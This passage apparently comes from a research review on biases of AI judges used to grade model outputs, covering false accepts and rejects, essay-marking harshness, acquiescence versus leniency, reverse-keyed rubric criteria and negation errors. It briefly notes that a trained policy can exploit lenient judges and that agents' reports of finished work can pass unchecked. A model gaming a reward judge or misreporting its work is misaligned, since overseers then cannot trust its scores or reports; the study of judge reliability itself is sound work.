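GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro made almost the same number of errors, 121 and 129, but most of GLM's were false accepts and most of DeepSeek's were false rejects. The contrast was sharpest on 124 answers where at least 90% of the set-ups, but not all, agreed. Gemini 3.7 Flash made 27 errors on these answers, all false accepts, and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, made 21, all false rejects. These counts are small, but the difference between the two models is too large to be due to chance.

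The study's method could hide over-acceptance. When at least 90% of the set-ups agreed about an answer, Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the majority's verdict as the truth. They decided only the remaining 47 answers by hand. If nearly all the set-ups wrongly accepted an answer, the study would count them as right. The programming study shows that judges can share such errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found shared errors on medical rubrics, where three language models repeated another judge's errors 56% of the time, about twice as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

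On the 47 answers decided by hand, false accepts made up between 60% and 97% of errors, depending on the model. But most of these answers were wrong. Gemini 3.7 Flash wrongly accepted about 30 of them, so at least that many must have been incorrect. A judge that was equally likely to misjudge a right answer and a wrong one would therefore also have made most of its errors by accepting. A share of 97% still points to leniency, but a share of 60% could be due to the mix of answers alone.

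Some judges are too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, a judge compared answers with an official one and agreed with human raters in 88.3% of cases. It failed answers that people considered correct in 10.8% of all cases and passed answers they considered incorrect in only 0.9%. Its false-reject rate, the share of correct answers it failed, was therefore 15%, and its false-accept rate, the share of incorrect answers it passed, was about 3%. The judge tended to fail answers that were consistent with the facts but left out detail. Answers of this kind earned too much credit in the warfarin example.

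### Essay marking

The largest body of evidence for harsh judges comes from *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), in which 12 models marked 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam. The essays were in Portuguese and were scored from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of the 12 models gave lower marks on average than the human reference. The averages ranged from 189 points below the reference, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, to 30 points above it, for Llama 3.3 70B.

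Differences of this size can decide who passes. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed on their human marks but failed on the marks from Amazon's Nova Lite, one of the harsher judges.

The human marks came from websites that correct practice essays, and nothing is known about the individual markers, who may have been generous. But Sunkavalli also tested 11 of the judges on 1,400 English essays that two trained people had each marked. Every judge was harsher than the trained markers on all four sets of essays. Averaged over the sets, the gap ranged from 12% to 31% of the scale, depending on the judge. The two trained markers differed by only about 1%.

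A judge that is harsh on average may still be generous to bad work. On the Portuguese essays, the judges scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human marks and the strongest fifth 216 points below them. Part of that generosity is a statistical illusion. Some essays are in the bottom fifth because a human marker was unusually hard on them, and almost any second marker would score them higher.

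To remove the illusion, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by the first person's mark and compared the judges' marks with the second person's. The judges still compressed the scale on two of the four sets, but they showed no such pattern on the third and the reverse on the fourth. A judge whose average marks are harsh may therefore still give weak work more than it deserves, which is the fault that matters most in training.

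### Why accuracy and correlation can hide either fault

Accuracy depends on how much of the work is bad as well as on the judge. If $p$ is the share of bad work,

$$\text{accuracy} = p\,(1-\text{false-accept rate}) + (1-p)\,(1-\text{false-reject rate}).$$

Only 7.5% of the comments in the programming study were invalid, so a judge that accepted everything would have been right 92.5% of the time. AICET's *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, the Singapore team's summary of its study, describes the judges as practically rubber-stamping everything. The table applies the formula to the rates in that study, first with its actual share of invalid comments and then with an even split between valid and invalid comments.

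| Judge | Accuracy, 7.5% invalid | Accuracy, 50% invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 92.5% | 50.0% |
| Passes 96% of valid comments, catches 25% of invalid | 90.7% | 60.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.5% | 68.7% |

The order is reversed. A developer who chose a judge by its accuracy on the original data would rank a judge that accepts everything above Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A high accuracy score can also hide excessive strictness when most of the work is bad. The agent that Andrade and colleagues tested in OSWorld failed 78% of its tasks, so a judge that rejected every run would have been 78% accurate. Gemini 2.5 Flash was only 71% accurate as a judge.

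Two judges can have similar accuracy on realistic data but differ greatly in how well they separate good work from bad. The advantage that good work keeps over bad is 1 minus the sum of the judge's two error rates. The typical judge in the programming study is about 91% accurate and has an advantage of 0.21, while the strict legal judge is 88% accurate and has an advantage of 0.82.

Correlation misses a different kind of error, because it doesn't change when a judge raises or lowers every score by the same amount. Suppose three essays deserve 400, 600 and 800 points. A judge that gives them 250, 450 and 650 and one that gives them 450, 650 and 850 would both correlate perfectly with the correct marks. The 12 judges on the Portuguese essays all had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56 with the human marks, although their average marks differed by up to 219 points. Zhu's judge had a correlation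 of 0.92 with the true scores, although nearly all its errors were in the same direction.

Shifting every score by the same amount matters when there is a pass mark, but much less when training compares several answers to the same prompt, as in the method Gunjal and colleagues used. Taking 150 points off every answer leaves the differences between them unchanged. False accepts are more harmful in this kind of training because they raise the scores of bad answers but not those of good ones.

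### Where over-acceptance is common

Several smaller results also suggest that judges accept too much, though some are stronger evidence than others. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges and found that 60–65% of the three best judges' errors were false accepts. This is weak evidence, because a judge equally likely to err on right and wrong answers would produce the same share if 60–65% of the answers were wrong.

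In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), five models rated their own and one another's assessments of merchants' risk. Their ratings averaged 0.46 points higher than those of a panel of 26 payment-industry experts, and were higher in 23 of the 25 pairings of judge and author. The judges used a rating scale here, as they did on the essays, but erred in the opposite direction.

Safety judges also differ from one another. *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests whether models' answers respect human rights, found that three judges missed violations more often than they wrongly reported them. For one of them, Fanar, missed violations outnumbered false alarms by as much as twenty to one. Another judge made more false alarms than misses.

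AI judges over-accept most when they must find for themselves what is wrong with plausible work, such as a comment on a program or an agent's report that it has finished. On these tasks, nearly every judge tested leaned towards acceptance, and weaker judges often missed more than half of the bad work. Over-acceptance is milder on Zhu's checklists, where the judge looks for one stated claim at a time, though that result comes from a single model.

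AI judges make fewer errors when they have an official answer to compare with, and whether they wrongly accept or wrongly reject answers then depends more on the model. When judges rate on a scale, the evidence is mixed on whether they are too lenient or too harsh, and the result depends partly on how strict the human markers are.

Better models should reduce the problem, since GPT-5 outperformed smaller models and the ratio was narrower among the best judges in *OSReward*. But newer judges will also have to grade stronger policies, whose mistakes are harder to spot. Gemini 3.7 Flash is one of the most recent judges in these studies and also one of the most lenient, at least on answers from another Gemini model.

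No study has sampled judges and tasks widely enough to estimate what share of all judges accept too much. A developer also can't tell from the model alone whether a judge will accept too much, because the tendency can vary by task. Claude Haiku 4.5 made nearly all its errors on Zhu's checklists by accepting too much, leaned only slightly toward accepting on the exam answers, and was the harshest of 11 judges on the English essays.

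## Is the judge agreeing with the question or approving of the answer?

Most published figures can't be used to tell whether a judge that passes too much bad work is acquiescent or lenient. In *ProfBench* (2025), a test built on rubrics that need professional knowledge, a judge sees an answer and one criterion and replies yes or no. The judge's bias is the share of criteria it marks as met minus the share human experts mark as met. A bias of +0.10 means the judge says yes too often, but either acquiescence or leniency could cause it. The false-accept rates that Jain and colleagues, Andrade and colleagues, and Zhu measured have the same limitation.

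### A simple model of the two faults

Suppose a judge checks a large batch of criteria, and the answers truly meet a share $q$ of them. Let $a$ be the amount by which acquiescence raises the judge's yes rate, whatever the question asks. Let $l$ be the amount by which leniency raises the share of criteria that the judge takes to be met. On positively keyed items, such as "Does the answer give the maximum daily dose?", both push the yes rate up:

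$$Y_{\text{positive}} = q + a + l$$

On the reversed version, "Does the answer leave out the maximum daily dose?", the correct yes rate is $1-q$. Acquiescence still adds yeses, but leniency now removes them:

$$Y_{\text{reverse}} = 1 - q + a - l$$

The balanced score is the average of the credit for a yes on the first item and the credit for a no on the second:

$$\frac{Y_{\text{positive}} + (1 - Y_{\text{reverse}})}{2} = \frac{(q + a + l) + (q - a + l)}{2} = q + l.$$

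Acquiescence has dropped out and leniency has stayed. Adding the two yes rates instead of subtracting them isolates acquiescence:

$$\frac{Y_{\text{positive}} + Y_{\text{reverse}}}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + a$$

With $q = 0.4$, $a = 0.3$ and $l = 0.1$, the judge says yes to 0.8 of the positively keyed items and to $1 - 0.4 + 0.3 - 0.1 = 0.8$ of the reverse-keyed ones. The balanced score is $(0.8 + (1 - 0.8))/2 = 0.5$, which is closer to the true 0.4 than the 0.8 from the positively keyed items alone. The average of the two yes rates is 0.8, and subtracting the balanced score of 0.5 recovers $a = 0.3$.

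The table compares this judge with two others that look identical on a normal rubric. In all three cases, the answers actually meet 40% of the criteria.

| Judge | $a$ | $l$ | Yes rate, positively keyed | Yes rate, reverse-keyed | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only acquiescent | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Some of both | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Only lenient | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

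A developer can calculate $a$ from the judge's replies alone, without knowing which answers are good. Leniency is harder to measure because the replies reveal only the sum $q + l$. To separate $q$ from $l$, the developer needs trustworthy human marks or answers with known contents, like the ones Zhu assembled.

The algebra comes from questionnaires. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, write a respondent's answer to an item as

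$$x = m + k(\theta - m) + b + \varepsilon,$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta$ is the trait, $b$ is the response bias, $\varepsilon$ is noise, and $k$ is +1 for a positively keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. Setting $m = 0.5$, $\theta = q + l$ and $b = a$ gives the two yes rates above. Meyer and colleagues point out that a wish to look good would show up in the trait and not in the bias, since it pushes positively keyed and reverse-keyed answers in opposite directions. Leniency has the same effect on a judge's verdicts.

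### Where the cancelling fails

A judge that always says yes has a yes rate of 1 on both kinds of item, so its balanced score is $(1 + 0)/2 = 0.5$ for every answer, good or bad. The policy can't exploit such a judge or learn from it, because the training algorithm can't rank 16 answers that all have the same score. Five of the 56 language models that Meyer and colleagues tested behaved this way on a personality questionnaire, giving the same number for all 300 items.

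In milder cases, very good work scores too low because the yes rate can't exceed 1, just as very cheerful people score too low when they reach the top of a rating scale. If the answers meet 0.9 of the criteria and $a$ is 0.3, the formula gives a yes rate of 1.2 on positively keyed questions, but the real rate stops at 1. The yes rate on reverse-keyed questions is 0.4, so the balanced score is 0.8 instead of 0.9.

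The model also assumes that acquiescence adds the same amount to both yes rates. A judge might instead say yes automatically on a share $d$ of the items and decide the rest on their merits. If it takes a share $s$ of those remaining criteria to be met, the balanced score is

$$\frac{d}{2} + (1-d)s.$$

This habit pulls every score towards 0.5 instead of cancelling out. With $d = 0.4$, an answer that deserves 0.4 gets 0.44, and an answer that deserves 0.9 gets 0.74. When the judge automatically says yes to both versions of a single doubtful criterion, an answer that deserves no credit gets half. With only the positively keyed item, it would have got full credit.

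### The four-cell audit

To find out which fault a judge has, a developer can take answers known to be good and answers known to be bad on some criterion, and ask about each with both keyings. That makes four cells. Each fault causes errors in a different pair of them:

| Fault | Good answer, positively keyed (correct reply: yes) | Bad answer, positively keyed (no) | Good answer, reverse-keyed (no) | Bad answer, reverse-keyed (yes) |
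|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-saying | right | wrong | wrong | right |
| No-saying | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| Leniency | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| Harshness | wrong | right | wrong | right |
| Overlooking the reversal | right | right | wrong | wrong |

Real judges will have a mixture of these faults, so the developer needs to work with accuracies. If half the answers are good and half are bad, the model gives

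$$a = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{accuracy where yes is correct} - \text{accuracy where no is correct}),$$

$$l = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{accuracy on good answers} - \text{accuracy on bad answers}).$$

The gap in accuracy between positively keyed and reverse-keyed items measures how often the judge overlooks or misunderstands the reversal. If the judge makes this mistake equally often on good and bad answers, the errors affect neither $a$ nor $l$. An audit need not be large, since 200 independent verdicts in each cell, at an accuracy of about 80%, give a 95% margin of error of about 0.03 on both $a$ and $l$.

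Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, ran a test with these four cells, though on logic questions instead of other models' answers. They gave 29 models short premises containing words such as "probably", "might" and "must", and asked whether a conclusion followed. For example, "Savir must be at the party" implies that he is probably there, but "Savir might be at the party" does not. Each question came in an affirmative form ("Is it true that...?") and a negated one ("Is it false that...?"), with several other wordings of each. The models had to answer with little or no step-by-step reasoning.

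Hasan and colleagues report a yes/no bias equal to $2a$. They don't calculate the lean towards accepting conclusions, but it follows from the four accuracies they publish. The last two columns here apply the formulas above, treating valid conclusions as good answers and invalid ones as bad.

| Model | Valid, affirmative | Invalid, affirmative | Valid, negated | Invalid, negated | $a$ | $l$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
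| Qwen3 0.6B | 99.7% | 3.0% | 16.0% | 87.8% | +0.42 | +0.06 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 90.5% | 31.1% | 52.2% | 44.0% | +0.13 | +0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.4% | 64.8% | 63.6% | 49.1% | +0.05 | +0.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.2% | 87.0% | 76.2% | 24.8% | −0.12 | +0.13 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 67.1% | 88.7% | 71.0% | 23.9% | −0.17 | +0.06 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 45.0% | 99.3% | 79.7% | 1.6% | −0.33 | +0.06 |

Qwen3 0.6B's bias is almost entirely towards saying "yes". Claude Opus 4.7 looks even-handed on affirmative questions, with errors on 11% of valid conclusions and 13% of invalid ones. But its results on negated questions suggest that it has two biases, one towards the word "no" and one towards accepting the conclusion, which offset each other when the question is affirmative. A developer who tested it only with affirmative questions would miss both.

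The direction of the yes/no bias varied by model, with 15 of the 29 leaning towards yes and 14 towards no. Even within the Qwen3 family, the models with 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters leaned towards yes, while those with 4, 14 and 32 billion leaned towards no. Hasan and colleagues also measured each model's accuracy separately on questions whose correct answer was yes and questions whose correct answer was no, and took the lower of the two. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure. Only nine models beat that, and seven of them leaned towards no. By the formula for $l$, however, all nine leaned towards accepting conclusions, by 0.08 to 0.19.

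That last result may have a simpler cause than leniency. The test has ten valid patterns of inference and only three invalid ones, one of which is a well-known fallacy. If the invalid patterns are harder, models will make more errors on them even without a general tendency to accept. An audit of a judge can avoid this problem by using pairs of answers that differ only in whether they meet the criterion.

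The wording of a reversed question matters even more for models than for people. When Hasan and colleagues asked whether a conclusion was "incorrect" or "invalid", the models were right 52% of the time. When they asked whether it was "not correct" or "not valid", accuracy fell to 34%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 said yes to 24% of the questions worded with "incorrect" and 85% of those worded with "not correct", although the right answers were the same. "Is it not correct that...?" can sound like a request for agreement, and the models may have taken it that way. An audit that used this wording could mistake a competent judge for one biased toward yes.

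### Which way models lean in questionnaires

Meyer and colleagues tested the largest set of models on a questionnaire with both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. They gave 300 personality items to 56 models (46 open and ten proprietary) and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. For each trait, between 40% and 60% of the items were reverse-keyed.

Their main test uses the correlation $\rho$ between respondents' average answers to the positively keyed items and to the reverse-keyed ones. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those who agree more with "I worry about things" agree less with "I keep my cool", so the correlation is negative. If they differ mainly in how readily they agree, it is positive. The share of the variation between respondents that comes from response bias is

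$$\frac{1 + \rho}{2}.$$

For neuroticism, $\rho$ was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among models, which means bias accounted for 9% of the variation between people and 84% of the variation between models. Across the five traits, the ranges were 9 to 16% for people and 81 to 90% for models. The percentages for models describe how models differ from one another, not how much of a model's answers bias determines. They could be high partly because the models' measured personalities hardly differ.

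Some models were biased towards agreement and others towards disagreement. Meyer and colleagues take this as evidence against sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, as the explanation, because sycophancy should push every model towards agreement. The result barely changed when they left out the reversed items that contained a negation, so misread negations don't explain it either.

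More capable models had less bias, but still some. On an index of the average size of the bias across personality and risk questionnaires, proprietary models scored 0.23, open models 0.48 and the average person 0.09. Larger open models were about as biased as smaller ones.

Across the study's 29 questionnaires and tasks, a model's answers were consistent with one another almost exactly to the extent that the items were keyed the same way. The average correlation between items was 0.61 where nearly all items had the same keying, and close to zero where the keying was balanced. Most rubrics have the same keying throughout, so a judge's verdicts on different criteria could likewise agree because of a shared bias, even if the judge had read the answers badly.

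### Does Braun's study show a bias towards "no"?

Braun's conclusion that models lean towards "no" in English depends on a questionable baseline. Braun compared how often a model said "no" with how often it chose the second option in a neutral question, such as "void" when asked whether a clause was valid or void. That works for "Do you agree that this clause is valid?", where "no" means void. But "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means valid, so the matching baseline is the first option. Llama 3.1 8B chose the first option in 2,915 of 3,394 neutral questions but said "no" to only 1,390 of the "disagree" questions, so it moved away from "no" when measured against the matching baseline.

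The half-sum avoids the problem because it needs no neutral question. Applied to Braun's counts for the English "agree" and "disagree" questions, it gives:

| Model | Yes to "Do you agree...?" | Yes to "Do you disagree...?" | $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | +0.13 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | +0.10 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | +0.14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | +0.15 |
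| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | −0.01 |

An unbiased model's yes rates on the "agree" and "disagree" questions would add up to 100%. GPT-4o's total was close to that, but the other four models exceeded it by 20 to 30 points, so they leaned towards yes on this pair of questions. Overlooking the "dis" in "disagree" could explain the results for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma, which mostly said yes to the "agree" question. It can't explain the results for Mistral and Llama 3.3 70B, which said yes to that question less than half the time, because the same mistake would put their totals below 100%. In Polish all five models leaned towards yes, and in German the direction varied.

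Braun found that the models chose the first option less often when a neutral question became a plain yes/no question. But the neutral question always named that option first, so a preference for whatever comes first could have inflated the baseline. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes the general problem that a single "yes" combines the model's verdict, its bias toward the word, and its bias toward the word's position in the list of options. Reversing the question separates the verdict from the word, but if "yes" always comes before "no", a preference for the first option will still look like acquiescence.

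### Bias depends on the questions

The same model can lean towards yes on some questions and towards no on others. Bhatt and Ivanova (2025), in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, tested 16 open models from four families on two sets of questions. In each set, the correct answer was yes for half the questions and no for the other half. When the models saw only the question, all four families leaned towards yes on general-knowledge questions, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun. Three of the four leaned towards no on questions about a short text, such as whether Chao is helping Yan when the text says that Chao has made Yan's job easier. Adding an instruction and two worked examples reversed the direction for some families.

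The text questions are better evidence of a response habit than the general-knowledge questions, where too many yeses could mean that a model overestimates how many things bask in the sun. The text questions came in opposed pairs. For example, one asked whether Chao was helping Yan, and another asked separately whether Chao was hindering Yan.

Bhatt and Ivanova also tried to remove the bias by adjusting the probabilities a model gives "yes" and "no". Adjusting for the model's preference between the two words when it was given no question often overshot and reversed the bias. Adjusting based on other questions from the same set brought the bias close to zero and usually improved accuracy a little. This method assumes that half the correct answers are yes. On a rubric with only positively keyed criteria, it would remove excess yeses without showing whether they came from acquiescence or leniency.

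Lack of knowledge seems to make the bias worse. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' preference for negative answers was strongest on questions whose answers they didn't know. Supplying the relevant information or offering "I don't know" as an option reduced this preference, but asking for step-by-step reasoning increased it. Messick similarly explained acquiescence in people as a fallback for items they don't know how to answer, although these models fell back on "no".

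Average accuracy can hide a model's tendency to agree. In *FramingQA* (2026), each question names either the right answer or a wrong one, in plain and negated forms, so that agreement alone earns no credit. Some of the nine models tested had good average accuracy but almost never answered every framing of a question correctly.

### A scoring error that looked like acquiescence

Reverse-keyed items can also mislead researchers who score them wrongly. In 2026 Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė published an audit of 37 language models that answered a Lithuanian workplace survey in the role of real employees. The audit reported that GPT-5.4 mini was more acquiescent than people by 1.29 standard deviations of the human scores. In October, *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) corrected the figure to 0.21.

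The first mistake was that the 13 reverse-keyed items were already reversed in the file of human answers but not in the file of model answers. The second was that the index of acquiescence subtracted the average answer to reverse-keyed items from the average answer to positively keyed ones. Someone who agrees with everything scores zero on that index, and someone who answers consistently scores high. The corrected version uses half the sum of the two averages. GPT-5.4 mini had also ranked first as a simulated respondent, but it ranked tenth after the correction.

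The new audit covers 47 text-generating models and 14 decision models, which return a probability for each answer option instead of writing text. On the corrected index, the median text-generating model was only slightly more acquiescent than people. It typically agreed less than people did with positively keyed items and more with reverse-keyed ones, which suggests that its answers were pulled towards the middle of the scale.

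The decision models ranged from slightly less acquiescent than people to 3.5 standard deviations more. In several of them, nearly all the excess agreement was on the reversed items, which suggests misreading. People gave "I usually resist new ideas" an average of 1.86 out of 5, but Microsoft-Decision-1 gave it 3.86, as if it described openness. Ten of the 14 decision models agreed more than people did with both reversed and positively keyed items, though for four of those ten the difference on positively keyed items was slight.

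Forgetting to reverse the score of a negatively worded item would do more damage in a reward formula than in a survey. If a developer adds the criterion "The answer leaves out the maximum dose" without reversing its score, training will reward the omission. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė recommend checking the scoring direction with one item whose answer is known.

### How far these results carry over to judging

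A personality questionnaire is an extreme test of response habits. "I like to go to parties" has no true answer for a language model, so a habit of choosing high or low numbers can largely determine its response. A judge, by contrast, can check an answer against a criterion. If habits matter mainly when the model doesn't know the answer, they should have little effect on clear cases and more on doubtful ones, such as a vague sentence that may or may not meet a criterion. An audit containing only perfect and hopeless answers would therefore underestimate acquiescence on doubtful cases, where the policy is most likely to exploit it.

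Direct evidence shows that habits tied to the answer format persist in judging. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had seven judges score answers from five benchmarks twice, once on the usual scale and once with the numbers reversed, so that 1 meant excellent. After conversion, the two scores should match. Judges don't always repeat their own scores, so the researchers used the disagreement between two identical runs as a baseline. Reversing the numbers increased disagreement above this baseline in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark. On a set of summaries, Gemma 4 31B repeated its score 98% of the time with the same scale but only 81% of the time with the reversed one. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 86% and 82%.

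These results don't show whether the judges preferred high numbers or low ones, because Kim and colleagues counted disagreements regardless of direction. They also kept the original wording of the criteria, so the experiment can't detect a tendency to agree with assertions.

The answer words themselves can cause errors. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) asked models to judge correctness using labels whose usual meanings were swapped. When "no" meant correct, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.48, on a measure where guessing gives 0.5, and Qwen2.5 14B scored 0.80. When the digit 0 meant correct, they scored 0.75 and 0.84. Llama evidently handled a reversed digit code much better than a "no" that meant approval, so a judge that errs on a reverse-keyed criterion may still have judged the answer correctly.

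A model's record on questionnaires is a poor guide to its behaviour as a judge. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias was stable within a questionnaire but less so between questionnaires and behavioural tasks. Judging someone else's work is even less like answering a questionnaire, so the developer has to measure $a$ on the judge's own rubrics, with the prompt that training will use.

Some of the judges already measured accepted too much bad work even though their answer format had no assertion to agree with and no "yes" to prefer. The judges of programming feedback chose between "valid" and "invalid", and the judges of computer-using agents chose between success, partial success and failure. Both groups missed more bad work than most judges did. They may have habitually chosen the favourable label, which only a reversed version could rule out. But leniency is the more likely explanation,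 and balancing the questions would not remove it.

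## Does asking the question both ways help an AI judge?

Asking a judge about the same criterion in two opposite wordings can offset its tendency to say yes and show which verdicts are unreliable. Both benefits depend on the judge interpreting the reversed question correctly. Small and older models often fail to do this, and even recent models make more mistakes when the question contains "not".

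The evidence is easy to misread because researchers and developers reverse criteria in different ways. The table shows how they might reverse the warfarin criterion about paracetamol.

| Type of wording | Example | A yes counts |
|---|---|---|
| Original criterion | "The answer gives the maximum daily dose." | for the answer |
| Reversed criterion | "The answer leaves out the maximum daily dose." | against it |
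| Negated sentence with the same meaning | "The answer does not end without giving the maximum daily dose." | for it |
| Penalty criterion | "The answer recommends more than the maximum daily dose." | against it |

Only the reversed criterion can balance the original, because exactly one of the two is true of any answer. The negated sentence is harder to read but has the same correct reply as the original, so it doesn't offset the judge's tendency to say yes. A yes to the penalty criterion counts against the answer, but that criterion isn't the opposite of the original, since an answer that gives no dose meets neither.

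### A judge that said no both ways

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of reversed criteria in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*. They sampled 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which clinicians wrote the criteria, and took answers from two small open models, Gemma and Llama. Another model, Mistral-7B, rewrote the criteria to mean the opposite. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then checked each answer against both versions, and its verdict should have changed every time.

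| Verdicts on the two versions | Gemma's answers | Llama's answers |
|---|---|---|
| One met, the other not met | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| Both met | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| Neither met | 82.4% | 64.7% |

An acquiescent judge would say that both versions were met. This judge hardly ever did so, and its stuck verdicts were nearly all "no".

Reversing the criteria would make such a judge far more generous, because a "no" on a reversed criterion earns credit. By these counts, the judge passed Gemma's answers on at most 13% of the original criteria but would have credited them on at least 87% of the reversed ones.

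In some cases, the judge may have been right to answer no to both versions of a question. If the original criterion is "explains the risk of bleeding" and the reversal is "says that there is no risk of bleeding", an answer that never mentions bleeding meets neither. Bagaria and colleagues checked by hand that the meaning was reversed, but a pair like this could easily pass that check.

A second experiment suggests that the judge had no general habit of saying no. This time the criterion stayed the same, and Mistral-7B wrote one answer meant to meet it and another meant to violate it. Over 493 such pairs, the judge said yes about half the time, passing 59% of the answers meant to meet the criterion and 40% of those meant to violate it. The gap is only about 0.20, perhaps partly because Mistral-7B wrote some of the answers badly. Even so, a judge that does this poorly on ordinary criteria was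 unlikely to do well on reversed ones.

Qwen2.5-7B is a small model from 2024, so these figures are weak evidence about current judges. Newer judges do respond when the content of a rule changes. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), replacing a strict safety policy with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, depending on the judge, and at least 99% of those changes went from "unsafe" to "safe". But a loosened rule is easier to follow than a reversed one. The same judges also changed 6% to 9% of their verdicts when an exception was only moved elsewhere in the policy.

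### Negation causes errors of its own

A reversed criterion often contains a negation, which makes it hard to tell whether the reversal or the negation causes a judge's errors. In *NegT2IBench*, Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects by testing judges that look at images. Eight judges checked 600 generated images against prompts such as "a non-wooden bench", and three people labelled each image.

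For that prompt, the researchers could ask "Is the bench wooden?", where a yes counts against the image, or "Is the bench non-wooden?", where a yes counts in its favour. All eight judges agreed less with people when the question contained the negation. The plainly worded question worked better even though it was reverse-keyed, so reverse keying need not be a problem in itself.

The table shows four of the judges. The accuracy figures are for whole images. The fourth column gives the share of forbidden features for which the judge changed its answer between the two wordings, as it always should.

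| Judge | Accuracy, plain wording | Accuracy, negated wording | Reply changed | Images passed, plain → negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 88.5% | 84.7% | 77.5% | 33.5% → 36.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 86.5% | 77.8% | 62.1% | 32.8% → 44.5% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 86.3% | 77.7% | 51.1% | 33.3% → 40.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.2% | 78.3% | 40.7% | 24.5% → 14.7% |

People passed 34.3% of the images. The first three judges came close to that with the plain wording but passed too many images with the negated wording, so they must sometimes have said that the same bench was both wooden and non-wooden. Six of the eight judges became more generous with the negated wording and two became stricter, so a developer can't predict the direction of the errors from the wording alone.

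Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, wrote 12 criteria for how a counsellor should behave in a support conversation and tested negated versions with the same meaning. One criterion requires the counsellor to summarise the conversation in the final turn. Its negated version says that the counsellor does not finish the final turn without summarising, so yes is the good answer to both.

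Six low-cost models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judged Korean conversations using both forms. The two forms led to different verdicts in 12.1% of cases when the criteria were in English and 14.1% when they were in Korean. Rates were similar for another pair of equivalent wordings, one opening with a condition and the other ending with an exception.

Two different verdicts on the same requirement can't both be right. If 12.1% of the pairs conflict, at least 6% of the verdicts across all pairs must be wrong, and Han and Kim could establish this without human labels. The true error rate may be much higher, since a judge can also be wrong both times.

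The models differed widely on short conversations that Han and Kim built to test borderline cases. With Korean criteria, Claude Sonnet 5.5 changed its verdict in 3.8% of equivalent pairs and GPT-5.4 nano in 24.3%. With English criteria, the range was narrower, from 2.8% to 10.1%. Some of this variation is ordinary randomness, because GPT-5.4 nano was also the least consistent when identical requests were repeated.

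Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model that Han and Kim ran for comparison, was nearly consistent on the same borderline cases. It never changed its verdict between the plain and negated forms in English, and changed it in 3.5% of cases in Korean. Its consistency may be due to its size or to reasoning, which Han and Kim couldn't switch off for this model. Nearly a tenth of its verdicts were missing, mostly because its replies hit the length limit. Claude models wrote all the criteria and test cases, which may have favoured the Claude judges.

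In one conversation the counsellor summarised at the end, and Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised this under both English wordings and the plain Korean one. Under the negated Korean wording it returned "violated", explaining that the counsellor had summarised. The judge had read the evidence correctly but applied the rule backwards, so a developer who checked only whether its explanation was true would have missed the mistake. Across the models, the verdict on this criterion changed with the negation in Korean but not in English in 25 cases, and in 23 of them the verdict under the negated Korean wording differed from the other three.

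### Why a model can miss a "not"

Recent models can miss a "not" even in a very short question. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then negated them. Any city except Madrid correctly answers "What is not the capital of Spain?" When the original answer was correct, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated it for the negated question in 52% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in about 40%.

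People rarely ask questions like these, so the rates probably overstate the problem for a judge. The more useful finding is that models repeated the original answer more often when they were confident of it. Yoon and colleagues traced the reason inside several open models. A person can use the fact that Madrid is the capital to rule it out. In the models, the negation instead weakened the components that retrieve "Madrid" and strengthened those that favour other cities. When "Madrid" had strong enough support, the models still gave it as the answer.

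If judges handle criteria in a similar way, they will tend to overlook a negation when the evidence is clear, and acquiescence should appear mainly when the evidence is doubtful. Contradictory replies would then suggest misreading if they concern a plainly stated dose, and acquiescence if they concern a vague sentence. Nobody has yet tested this distinction on judges, but a developer could do so by including both clear and vague answers in an audit.

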